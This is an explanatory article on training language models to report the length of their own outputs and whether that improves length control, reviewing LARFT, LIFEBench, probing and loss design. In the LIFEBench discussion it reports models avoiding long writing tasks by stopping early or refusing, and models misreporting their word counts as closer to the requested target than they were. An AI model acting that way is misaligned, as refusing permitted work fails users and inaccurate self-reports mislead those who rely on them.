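# Training language models to report properties of their own outputs, and whether it improves control

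## The basic ideas behind self-report as an extra training task

Suppose a language model is asked for a 200-word summary and writes 150 words. Its developers count the words with a program, then show the model the summary, ask how many words it contains, and train it to answer "150". That answer is a self-report, meaning a statement by a model about its own output or behaviour that someone can check against a measurement. Anything the model writes can be used as a counting exercise, even if it misses the requested length. In *LARFT* (Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning), Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on such exercises while also rewarding them for hitting requested lengths. They hoped that a model which can measure its text would also keep better to length limits. This has to be tested, because counting the words in a finished text is a different task from stopping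 at the right word.

### How the training works

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a primer for researchers, names byte-pair encoding as the method modern models use to build that vocabulary. This algorithm repeatedly merges units that often occur side by side, so common words become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

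Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower a loss. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to chosen pairs of prompt and answer. The counting exercise is one such pair, with the 150-word text and the question as the prompt and "150" as the answer. The loss on that answer is the report loss, which Zhang and colleagues call the awareness loss.

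Reinforcement learning needs no correct answer to copy. The model produces an output, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Length suits this method because a program can check it. The reward in LARFT is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

where L is the number of words written and c the number requested. The 150-word summary gets 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. The algorithm samples several answers to the same request and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that four answers run to 120, 150, 210 and 320 words. Their rewards are 0.60, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.40, with an average of 0.675, so training makes the 150-word answer somewhat more likely although it falls 50 words short. Zhang and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of training on reward alone. They also point out that the reward acts on the whole text, so that the lesson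 about length arrives mixed with lessons about content.

The length reward is the main objective here, since it scores the behaviour that the developers want. The report loss is an auxiliary objective, an extra loss that they train beside the main one because they expect it to help. They multiply it by a weight, λ, and add it:

total loss = main loss + λ × report loss.

Both terms act on the same parameters, so practice in counting could change how the model writes. The exercises in LARFT use on-policy text, meaning text sampled from the model at that point in training, so they contain the lengths the model currently produces, including its mistakes.

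### Why word counts are hard

Tokens do not convert into words at a fixed rate. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares the tokenizers of many models and finds that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens. It also tests the common rule that a token is about 0.75 words. For the Claude and Gemini tokenizers, the few thousand most frequent English words come out well above that figure, while words drawn at random from a large dictionary average only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token. Even if a model had an exact token count, it would still have to work out the word count from the particular words in the text.

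However, the tokens do contain the information needed for counting. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof for the related case of counting a letter. The number of times a letter occurs in a text equals the sum of its occurrences in each token, so a model could in principle store one number per token and add them up. The same reasoning applies to counting words if the model can also recognise which tokens begin a new word.

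Adding up the words is also difficult, because a standard language model has no built-in word counter and ordinary prose contains no running total to look up. Training can nevertheless produce something like a counter. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, and found that it adds up token lengths into an approximate count of the characters since the last break. A simple linear formula applied to the activations (the network's internal values) after an early layer accounted for 98.5% of the variation in that count. When the researchers replaced the activations with those typical of a different count, the model's line-breaking changed accordingly, so the model does use the count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a similar representation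 in a small model trained only on line breaks, which forms at about the time the model starts to place the breaks correctly. Both results concern short distances, though. The longest lines in the Claude experiments had 150 characters, or roughly 25 words.

Exact counts over longer stretches are much less reliable. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and measured the length up to which each model counted exactly more often than not. The median was 50 items and the best result was 627. Across 77 models that could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, turning it on produced no median gain. Identical items are especially hard to count because a model cannot match a note made partway through to its place in the string, so these limits do not apply directly to counting words in prose.

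More relevant to self-reports, the same study found that early layers in six open models still carried a signal of the count past the point where answers went wrong, but later layers did not turn it into the right number. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models that counted lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a linear readout of its activations recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases. All seven models also counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item, which is evidence that tokenization does not explain all the errors. Part of the trouble with counting is therefore getting an existing count into the answer. Training on reports might fix that step without changing how the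 model otherwise handles length.

### Three things the extra task might teach

Suppose the training succeeds and the model now answers "150" for its 150-word summary. At least three abilities could produce that answer, and they have different effects on adherence, which is how closely an output meets a stated requirement.

The model may have learned to measure any text. If so, it could count the words in a newspaper article as accurately as those in its own summary, and training on newspaper articles would have worked equally well. This ability alone would probably do little to improve adherence to length instructions, because the model counts the words only after it has finished writing. It would help a model that drafts, counts and revises.

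Or the model may have learned (b) to track its own text while writing, so that it has some estimate of the length so far at every word. In that case, control should improve directly, because the model could begin to close its summary at around word 180 without being asked for a count. The gain should be largest in long texts, where models without such an estimate presumably drift furthest from the target length.

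Training a model to report the word count of a finished text may also help it track the count while writing. The model processes text strictly from left to right, so its activations at the hundredth word cannot depend on a question that comes after the last word. If report training leads it to build up a count as it reads, it can run the same computation as it writes. But it could instead learn to compute the total only when it reaches the question, which would not help it partway through a text. The report loss rewards both solutions equally because they give the same answer.

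The last candidate is that the model has learned (c) to know its own tendencies, for instance that it usually writes about 150 words when asked for 200. Such a model could state the likely length of an answer before writing it. It could also use this knowledge to correct a steady bias in length, but not to reduce scatter. If its answers to a 200-word request mostly fall between 130 and 170 words, allowing for the shortfall could move that range to between 180 and 220, but the answers would vary as much as before. The counting exercise gives only weak grounds for expecting this ability, because the model can count the words in a finished text without knowing its own habits. This ability is also the most relevant to claims of privileged access, which means that a model can predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can from the same evidence.

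### Accurate reports and adherent outputs

Report accuracy is how closely the self-report matches the measured property, regardless of what the user requested. Four possible outcomes of a request for 200 words show that it can vary independently of adherence.

| | Output meets the target | Output overshoots |
|---|---|---|
| Report is right | Writes 200 words, reports 200 | Writes 260 words, reports 260 |
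| Report is wrong | Writes 200 words, reports 260 | Writes 260 words, reports 200 |

A model that is asked for 200 words, writes 260, and reports 260 can count accurately but can't control its length. Something close to this happened in LARFT's experiments, where training on the counting task alone barely changed how well the model followed length instructions. A model could just as well write the requested 200 words and report 260, because a length reward can teach it when to stop without training it to report a count.

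A model that writes 260 words and reports 200 may simply be repeating the number in the request. If so, its reports will look accurate whenever its outputs are on target. This can distort an experiment, because any improvement in adherence will also show up as an improvement in report accuracy, even though the model has counted nothing. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by leaving the original request out of the counting prompt.

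### Where the idea comes from

Training on extra tasks to improve a main one is well established in reinforcement learning. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained an agent to find its way through three-dimensional mazes in which rewards were rare. Its extra tasks included changing the pixels in a chosen part of the screen as much as possible and predicting from three recent frames whether a reward was about to come. These tasks affected the agent's moves only by shaping the parts of the network that all the tasks shared. The agent reached 87% of expert human performance on average, against 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks, and learned about ten times faster. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also explains that auxiliary tasks shape the network's features, which could then affect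 behaviour. A self-report task depends on the same indirect effect.

The other source of the idea is hindsight relabelling, which turns a failed attempt at one goal into a correct example of reaching a different one. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate it with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method therefore stores the attempt a second time, with the outcome it reached as the goal. They tested it on a puzzle in which an agent must turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with no sign of progress until the strings match. The standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits, and relabelling raised this to 50. *ARCHER* (2018) argues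 that replayed successes bias learning because the algorithm overestimates how likely they are, and proposes weighting real and hindsight rewards differently.

In language models the goal is an instruction, so relabelling means rewriting the instruction. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) replaces each instruction with one that the model's own output does satisfy. *AgentHER* (2026) applies the idea to failed runs of AI agents, using one model to write a new request that the run would have fulfilled and another to check the match. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a robot's attempt to the instruction it carried out instead of the one it received. For instructions about length, *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prepares training data simply by setting the target to the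 length of the text the model produced, give or take up to five words when the target is in words.

In the opening case, that method would change "write 200 words" to "write 150 words" and train the model to produce the same summary again. LARFT keeps the text and the measured count of 150 but changes the task from writing to counting. Zhang and colleagues prefer this because a question about the count isolates length, while a rewritten request still ties it to content. ARCHER's objection also has less force here, since "150" is the right answer whatever the model was trying to do. But a rewritten request gives the model direct practice in meeting a length target. A counting question gives it practice in reading, so any benefit to adherence has to come through the parameters that counting and writing share.

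## Measuring what a model knows about its own length before training

A counting exercise can teach a model only what it does not already do well. If a model gives the correct count a probability of 0.99, the report loss is about 0.01 and training on it barely changes the parameters. In LARFT, Zhang and colleagues justify the exercise by tracing poor length control to an "intrinsic deficit in length cognition". Developers can check whether their own model has such a deficit before training by asking it to estimate the length of texts it has written and by looking for the length in its activations. These checks may disagree, because a model can fail to state a number that its activations contain.

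### Estimates of finished texts

Xiao and colleagues asked three open models to estimate the length of their own summaries: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters). They had the models write 1,000 summaries of long US government reports, each with a target length chosen at random between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. This second prompt included only the question and the summary, so the model could not repeat the target.

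This design yields two errors for every summary. The gap between the estimated and true lengths measures report accuracy, and the gap between the true length and the target measures adherence. All three models estimated the length of short texts well, but the average error of their estimates grew steadily with summary length. Xiao and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the study with targets of 100 to 400 words and of 5 to 30 sentences.

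A developer who repeats this test needs a baseline for the model's errors. If the summaries are spread evenly between 100 and 400 tokens, a model that always answers "250" will be wrong by 75 tokens on average, and its errors will be smallest for summaries near 250 tokens. Only a model that clearly beats this constant guess can be said to measure the length of its text.

In the study, estimating length accurately went together with keeping to length targets. Both kinds of error grew with length, and within the Qwen3 family better estimates came with better control. Llama estimated words much more accurately than tokens and also kept to word limits better. In the paper's main experiments, with targets between 100 and 400 in both units, Llama's summaries missed by an average of 109 tokens but only 33 words. Xiao and colleagues take these results as evidence that tracking length matters for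 controlling it.

However, the two errors could move together even if neither ability affected the other. Suppose a model writes 20% less than requested and, for some unrelated reason, underestimates the length of every text by 20%. Both errors will be about four times as large at 400 tokens as at 100 because the texts are longer. The comparison within the Qwen3 family involves only two models, and the larger one is probably better at both counting and following instructions for the same general reasons. Llama's training data may have taught it to estimate words and, separately, to write to word limits, since people ask for word counts far more often than for token counts.

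Counting skill also cannot easily explain some of the paper's own results. Qwen3-4B missed token targets by 58 tokens and word targets by 71 words when it summarised reports, but by 80 tokens and 28 words when it wrote short biographies. Its ability to count words presumably did not change between the two tasks, so something else must have affected how closely it kept to the targets, perhaps how much it had to say. Xiao and colleagues also found that models mostly kept to length better when an external counter gave them a count of what they had written, but this only shows that a model can use a count it is given.

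Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, split the length error into parts to get closer to its cause. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. In one test, the model had to copy a text and write a running number after every word. The researchers subtracted the errors it made when every word was the letter "A", which left the errors due to recognising words. These were 12 to 15% of the true count, or 13 to 24% when the unit was the token. The models made larger errors when asked for the total outright than when made to number the words in small steps. They could divide a word budget among the parts of a text almost perfectly, so planning was hardly a problem.

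From these tests, Yuan and colleagues attribute over 90% of the models' length error to recognising and counting words. That figure depends on their method, which divides the total error among the parts in proportion to each part's separately measured error. A model that counts badly therefore gets a large "counting" share even if it never relies on counting when it writes. To show that better estimates cause better control, researchers would have to improve only the estimates and test whether adherence to length instructions improves too.

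### A wider test of length control

*LIFEBench* (Wei Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark for length instructions. It contains 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering question answering, summarisation, reasoning and creative writing. It combines each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on 26 models.

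The benchmark reports two measures. Length deviation is the miss as a fraction of the target:

LD = (L − c) / c,

where L is again the length written and c the length requested. Averages of this number can mislead, because a text that is far too long cancels one that is far too short, so for exact targets the researchers average its absolute value. Even then a few runaway outputs can dominate. One model specialised in long texts has an average deviation of 506%. The length score avoids this by turning each deviation into a number between 0 and 100:

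LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short,

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is on target or too long.

The score falls faster for short texts because a user can cut surplus words but has to write missing ones. With "at most" and "at least", any text that satisfies the limit gets 100. For a request of exactly 200 words, the length score differs a good deal from LARFT's reward, which treats both directions alike:

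| Words written | Length deviation | Length score | LARFT reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50% | 8.2 | 0.50 |
| 150 | −25% | 28.7 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 250 | +25% | 60.7 | 0.75 |
| 300 | +50% | 36.8 | 0.50 |

The paper is inconsistent about the constant for long texts, which affects anyone recomputing the scores. It states a value of 2, but in its worked example a 50% overshoot scores 22.3, which corresponds to a constant of 3.

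Most of the models did poorly on exact targets. Only three averaged at least 60: o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). Scores dropped steeply at long lengths. GPT-4o scored 69 at 1,024 words, 16.5 at 2,048 and 1.6 at 8,192, where its texts were on average 86% off target. Even o3-mini fell from 66.9 at 4,096 words to 16.7 at 8,192. Scores for "at most" targets were much higher, with 19 models above 90, but a model can score well on these by always writing too little, so exact targets are the fairest test of control.

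Poor counting is only one possible reason for these failures. The researchers also found that models avoided long assignments, for instance by stopping early or refusing. At 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of cases on average. It is not obvious how a report loss would fix this avoidance.

### Self-reports that lean towards the target

*LIFEBench* tested whether models could accurately report the length of their responses when they missed the target. For a subset of 60 tasks with targets from 128 to 8,192 words, it explicitly asked each model to end its response with the actual word count, not the target. Most models wrote too much for short targets and under-reported their length, but wrote too little for long targets and over-reported it. In both cases the reported count was closer to the target than the actual count was, so a single bias towards the requested number explains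 both reporting errors. In an extreme case, GLM-4-9B-Chat's reports matched the target even when its texts did not.

Models that reported their length more accurately, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also kept to the target length better. The researchers see a meaningful link between the two abilities, but their design creates part of it, because a model that merely repeats the target as its report seems more accurate the closer its texts come to that target. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the target out, so their test is the better one for a developer to follow. Showing the target is still useful as a second test, because it shows how far a model assumes that it has complied.

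Another experiment in the benchmark tested counting during writing by instructing models to insert a marker after every 100 words in texts of 512 words or more. At short and moderate lengths, most models placed the markers close to 100 words apart. In longer texts some became less accurate, and the gaps from Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 50 to 800 words. Others, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, stayed precise at all lengths. A model may therefore be able to count 100 words and still misjudge the total, which suggests that part of the difficulty is adding up the count over a long text.

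### Does explicit reasoning remove the deficit?

A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps before its final answer, so it can draft a text and count the words first. *LIFEBench* examined the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model wrote a draft, counted the words, and revised or rewrote the draft if the length was wrong. *LIFEBench* concluded that this helped somewhat with short texts and failed with long ones.

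The benchmark scores do not fully support this. Thinking made almost no difference to Claude's score at 16 words (58.0 with it and 58.5 without), but raised it from 25.9 to 36.1 at 8,192 words, which is still poor. Of the six reasoning models on the benchmark that can be compared with a counterpart that answers directly, four had higher average scores on exact targets, by 0.2 to 5.9 points. The other two scored lower, with Gemini 2.0 Flash losing 4.4 points and DeepSeek-R1 falling 6.6 points behind DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is rough because some of these pairs also differ in their training, but it agrees with Dai and Fan's result that switching on reasoning brought no median gain in exact counting. Something more specific than the ability to reason at length must have set o3-mini apart, since o1-mini, another reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged only 48.3.

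The newest models in the benchmark date from spring 2025, so developers cannot assume that a current model has the same weaknesses. A model that drafts and counts reliably may show none of them in its final answers. But drafting and counting make it slower to respond, and its developers may still want the same control without the draft. They should run the tests both with and without reasoning, since the report loss might be useful in only one mode.

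### What the activations contain

So far the evidence concerns stated knowledge, the numbers that models write when someone asks. A linear probe tests for encoded knowledge instead. It is a simple formula,

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

in which the h's are the model's activations at some point in the text. Researchers record these activations for many texts of known length, choose the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest error, and then try the formula on new texts. The model itself does not change. Because the formula can only multiply and add, it cannot do much counting of its own. If it predicts the length well, the network must already have put that information into an easily readable form.

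Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested whether a model's activations reveal how long an answer will be before the model starts writing it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on five sets of ordinary questions, including school mathematics and trivia, and on two artificial tasks that required counting up or down to a given number. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a probe to predict from them the total number of tokens in the answer.

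The baseline was a constant guess, the median length for that set of questions. The probe beat it in every combination of model and dataset tested. When Llama counted down from a number, where the prompt fixes the length of the answer, the probe missed by 5 tokens and the constant guess by 150. On ordinary questions the advantage was smaller, and the probe's error was 57 to 88% of the baseline's. For Llama on school mathematics, the probe missed by 42 tokens and the constant guess by 59.

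Some of the probe's 42-token error is unavoidable for any predictor that sees only the prompt, because the model's answers to the same question vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each mathematics problem ten times and found that an answer's length typically differed by 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. If 35 tokens is taken as the practical limit, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the constant guess.

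But a good part of this success may come from information in the question. A simple statistical model using only the prompt's length and words achieved half of the probe's improvement. Wordy problems may need more steps, for instance. The other half is more interesting, although a better predictor using only the prompt might account for some of it.

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict, at every token of the answer, how many tokens were still to come. If the model fixed a length at the start, this probe could do no better than subtracting one from the initial estimate for each token written. It beat that countdown by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations, roughly equalled it in two and did worse in five. So in most cases the activations gain new information about the remaining length as the answer develops. The researchers also trained the same kind of probe with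 the correct counts shuffled. On Llama's mathematics answers, the error rose from about 35 tokens to 67, almost as bad as the constant guess, so the original result does not come merely from the probe having many weights to fit.

The probes generalized only partly to other material. Those trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on the artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A probe that works on counting tasks may therefore rely on something specific to those tasks, and developers should fit their probes to the kind of text they want the model to control.

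### From encoded length to usable length

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may never use it. Merzouk and colleagues tried to address this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. When they added the probe's weights, scaled up or down, at one late layer of Llama, the average length of its mathematics answers changed from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. This is suggestive, but they did not test whether a random vector of the same size would also change the length, and they chose the layer and the range after seeing the results. At an earlier layer, even modest steering towards longer answers made two thirds of them reach the 1,024-token limit. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not establish that the model uses this information without steering.

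The ordinary questions did not ask for any particular length, so the probes predicted how many tokens an answer would naturally take. To write exactly 200 words, however, a model has to know how many words it has written so far and compare that with the target. It could encode a fair estimate of its answer's total length but only a vague count of the words already written. The experiments also excluded every answer that had not ended after 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of the answers in one dataset, so they cannot explain the collapse that *LIFEBench* found at 2,048 words and beyond.

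Ait Hou and colleagues found more direct evidence that models fail to state what they encode. In their experiments on counting lists of at most 15 items, probes recovered the true count in most cases where the model answered incorrectly. To test whether this holds for texts of several hundred words, developers would have to train probes to predict the word count of their own model's outputs, then compare the probes' errors with those of the model's stated estimates.

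If the probe finds the right count but the model states the wrong one, the report loss mainly has to teach the model to put an existing number into words. Report accuracy could improve quickly, but there is little reason to expect better adherence, because the model does not need to state a count to stop at the right place. If the probe fails as well, the count may be missing, or the network may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Training on reports then has a better chance of changing how the model writes, since it may force the network to build a running count it lacked. If the model already reports its lengths accurately but keeps missing its targets, developers have little to gain from a report loss and should look for the fault in how the model plans or ends its texts.

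## Choosing the property and building the report examples

Developers who find that their model lacks length knowledge can build training examples from the answers it produces anyway. LARFT does this at every training step, alongside the length reward. The procedure for a request to write a 200-word summary is as follows.

1. The model writes several answers, four in the published settings.
2. A program counts the words in each answer, for instance 150. The length reward needs this count too, so the label costs nothing extra.
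3. The program puts the answer into a new prompt that asks for the number of words. This prompt leaves out the original request.
4. The true count, "150", becomes the label.
5. The training code computes the report loss on the label's tokens only:

report loss = −Σ log P(label token | counting prompt, earlier label tokens).

The published description of LARFT is inconsistent about several of these steps, so anyone reproducing the method has to make some of the choices themselves.

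### How a loss on the label reaches the text

The text in a counting prompt may run to thousands of tokens and the label to about ten, but the loss on the label can still change how the model processes all of the text. To predict "150", the model uses attention to draw on its activations at earlier tokens, which it computes with the same weights it uses everywhere else. To find the changes that would have made "150" more likely, the training algorithm traces the computation back through the activations at every word. If a different activation at the fortieth word would have improved the final count, the weights shift toward producing it. Masking the text, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss, therefore doesn't freeze the weights that process it.

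Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂(loss at position j) / ∂(weights as used at position i).

In a counting example, only the label positions have a loss, so the text positions are trained only through terms where i is in the text and j is in the label.

To see how much such terms matter, the researchers removed every term that links a position to a later loss. Their artificial task sometimes required a small model to add up a function of each of the ten preceding numbers. The efficient solution is to compute the function as each number arrives and store the result for later, which the model learned to do with ordinary training. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the ordinarily trained model's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 without the cross-position terms and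 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. A running word count is similar because it is of little use at most words but valuable at the end.

Wu and colleagues found that small models such as GPT-2 do little of this preparation on natural language. It increased with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, slightly below the size of the smallest model in LARFT. Training on the label can therefore affect how a model produces the text, but the effect may be small.

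*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow each answer with a prediction of how another model, the judge, would score it. The scores run from 0 to 9 and cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The method, SEE (Self-Evaluation Elicitation), alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the judge's actual scores. The fine-tuning applies the loss only to the score tokens, which the researchers expect to make the predictions more accurate without changing the answers. LARFT masks the loss in the same way but relies on the update to change how the model writes.

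SEE's own results cast some doubt on whether the mask protects the answers. When the researchers removed the reinforcement learning weight updates, answer quality fell by 0.062 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it more than 0.05 below the untrained model's on three of the four benchmarks. The masked training may therefore have made the answers worse, although the judge preferred the two models' answers about equally often in direct comparisons.

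Removing the mask would be riskier still, because the model would also learn to reproduce the text in the prompt, including answers that missed their targets. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues tried SEE without the mask, answer quality dropped on all four benchmarks.

### What counts as a word

The LARFT paper describes its counter as treating each Chinese character as a word and splitting English text at spaces. The published pattern handles English slightly differently, counting each unbroken run of unaccented letters, digits, straight apostrophes and hyphens as a word, so any other character ends a word.

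| Text | Published pattern | Split at spaces |
|---|---|---|
| A 3.5-fold rise, roughly | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 people | 3 | 2 |
| naïve | 2 | 1 |
| don’t (with a curly apostrophe) | 2 | 1 |
| Smith & Sons | 2 | 3 |

The two methods give nearly the same count for most prose. But if a text has 200 words when split on spaces and contains ten contractions with curly apostrophes, the pattern counts 210 words, and the length reward drops from 1 to 0.95. The counting prompt specifies only that words include Chinese characters and English words or numbers, so the model has to learn the rest of the convention from the labels.

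LARFT uses the same count for the reward and the label, which at least keeps the two tasks consistent. Developers should also measure report accuracy with the counter that produced it, or they'll mistake a difference between counters for an error by the model. They should check that the counter's definition of a word matches what users expect, because the model will learn to write and report by that definition.

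### The counting prompt

LARFT's algorithm puts the text before the question, but the template in the paper's appendix puts the instruction to count before the text. These are different tasks because a language model can attend only to earlier tokens.

If the text comes before the question, the model has to form any running count without being told to, so it would probably also form one while writing. If the question comes first, it can affect how the model processes every word that follows. The model might then learn to count only when told to, and its reports would improve but its writing might not. However, a request for a 200-word summary also comes before the text, so it might trigger the same counting. Only an experiment that compares how well the model follows length requests after training with each order could settle this.

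There is good evidence that prompt order can matter a lot in other tasks. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that models answer multiple-choice questions over 14 percentage points more accurately when the passage comes before the question and options. The study traces the gap to attention, because the model processes options placed before the passage without access to it. A counting prompt has no options, and the answer comes last in either order, so the result doesn't show which order is better for counting. It does mean that anyone reproducing LARFT shouldn't treat the order as a minor detail. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, which should show which order they used.

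Leaving out the original request stops the model from copying the target, but it also removes any sign of who wrote the text. The template refers only to "the provided text", so the prompt would be the same if a journalist had written the summary. In their summary for lay readers, Zhang and colleagues describe the model as guessing the length of "the text it just produced". That is true of the training data, but nothing in the prompt indicates it. Training on the label teaches the model a fact about a text, and separate tests are needed to find out whether it also teaches the model something about itself.

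Some properties can't be judged without the request. A judge needs the question to rate how helpful an answer is, so SEE keeps both. Its prompts contain no score to copy, although a model could still guess a typical score from the kind of question. For word counts, developers who want to keep the request could change the number in it. If the prompt shows a request for 300 words above a 150-word summary, a model that copies the target gets the answer wrong.

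Keeping the request in the report examples would also allow the question about the count to come directly after the answer, in the same conversation. The model would then have the same context before its text as it had while writing, so its activations at each word would be the same. LARFT's prompt instead presents the text as material to analyze, which the model may process differently from its own answer.

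### Which texts to label

A 150-word newspaper article and the model's own 150-word summary give equally correct counting labels. The main reason to prefer the model's own text is that it makes the task closer to writing. Because the sentences are like those the model produces, a count that forms when it reads them is more likely to form when it writes.

However, a model that never writes more than 1,500 words gets no practice at counting 4,000 if all the examples are its own outputs. LARFT's requests range from 10 to 4,000 words, but 64% are for 500 words or fewer and only 14.5% are for more than 1,000. If the model also stops early on the longest requests, the counting examples will include even fewer long texts than were requested. Adding long articles by other writers would easily fill this gap.

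Developers need fresh examples as training proceeds because the model's answers change. For this reason, Zhang, Shan and colleagues repeat their fine-tuning on the judge's scores after each round of reinforcement learning. An old label that records a count remains correct, but the model may no longer write that kind of text.

The LARFT paper is also inconsistent about whether to use every answer. Its text describes the counting task as a way to learn from answers that missed their target length, as in hindsight relabelling, but its algorithm makes a counting example from every answer. When the request is hidden, an answer that met a 200-word target is as useful for training the model to count as one that stopped at 150, so there is no good reason to discard it. Using only failures would also skew the examples towards the lengths the model misses most often, probably the long ones.

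The choice matters more if the prompt shows the original target, because copying the target gives the wrong count in every example built from a failure but the right count in examples built from successes.

Using every answer also requires more processing than the paper's estimate of the equivalent of one extra text per prompt, because four answers give four counting examples. The extra time is still modest, because a network can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write a new one token by token.

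Whichever texts they use, developers should check how the labels are distributed. In SEE, the judge gives most answers middling scores, so a random sample would contain few high or low ones. The researchers sort the examples into 25 groups, one for each combination of the five attributes and five score ranges, and draw from the groups in turn. When they selected examples at random instead, the agreement between predicted and actual scores fell by 0.020 to 0.024 on three benchmarks and by 0.009 on the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1. LARFT's algorithm has no such step, but it would be easy to add one that draws equally from several length ranges.

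### How to write the number

LARFT's label is the count between an opening and a closing tag. The tags make the count easy for a program to extract, but they account for most of the label's tokens and are the same every time. The model soon predicts them almost perfectly, so they add almost nothing to the loss. This is harmless if the training code adds up the token losses, as in the published equation. If it averages them, a label with nine tag tokens and three digits gives the number a quarter of the influence it would have alone. Using a bare number as the label avoids this dilution. Anyone who copies LARFT's weight for the report loss should check whether their code adds or averages the losses. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), a study of models that predict quantities by writing out numbers, leaves open how training on the words around a number affects its accuracy.

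More fundamentally, the standard loss doesn't reward near misses. Suppose the correct count is 200. One model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "199" and another assigns 0.9 to "900", while both assign 0.05 to "200". Both get a loss of about 3.0, although the first is almost right. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, explain that the loss treats numbers as unordered categories. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) makes the same point about single digits. If the correct score is 2, the loss is the same whether the model chooses 9 or 1.

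A model can still learn to count approximately. If it can distinguish 200 words from 900 but not from 199, it gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability over the numbers around 200. It learns which numbers are close from the examples rather than from the loss. *Decoding-based Regression* supports using the ordinary loss to train numerical predictions. A loss that includes distance could still speed up learning or reduce very large errors.

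The Number Token Loss of Zausinger and colleagues adds such a penalty for each digit:

penalty = Σ P(digit) × |digit − correct digit|.

If the correct digit is 5, the penalty is 0.5 when the model splits its probability evenly between 5 and 4, and 2 when it splits it evenly between 5 and 9. The ordinary loss is 0.69 in both cases. *From Pixels to Feelings* instead uses soft labels, which move some of the target probability from the correct number to others. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) proposes a loss that falls as the whole predicted distribution over numbers approaches the target.

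Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, argue against using numerical distance at all. They find that the Number Token Loss concentrates the model's probability too sharply, while DIST² (a soft-label method) spreads it too widely. They also point out that language models don't represent digits in numerical order. In the representations they plotted, 0 lay close to 8 rather than to 1. Their alternative pushes the model towards the correct digit without measuring how far off the others are, and it outperformed both methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. But part of their case is that digits often serve as symbols, as in dates and addresses. That argument is weak for a word count, where distance is what matters.

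A more serious weakness of single-digit penalties for counting is that they ignore place value. If the label is "200", a model that leans towards 199 and one that leans towards 100 both favour a 1 as the first digit. They get the same penalty for that digit, although the first model is off by one word and the second by 100.

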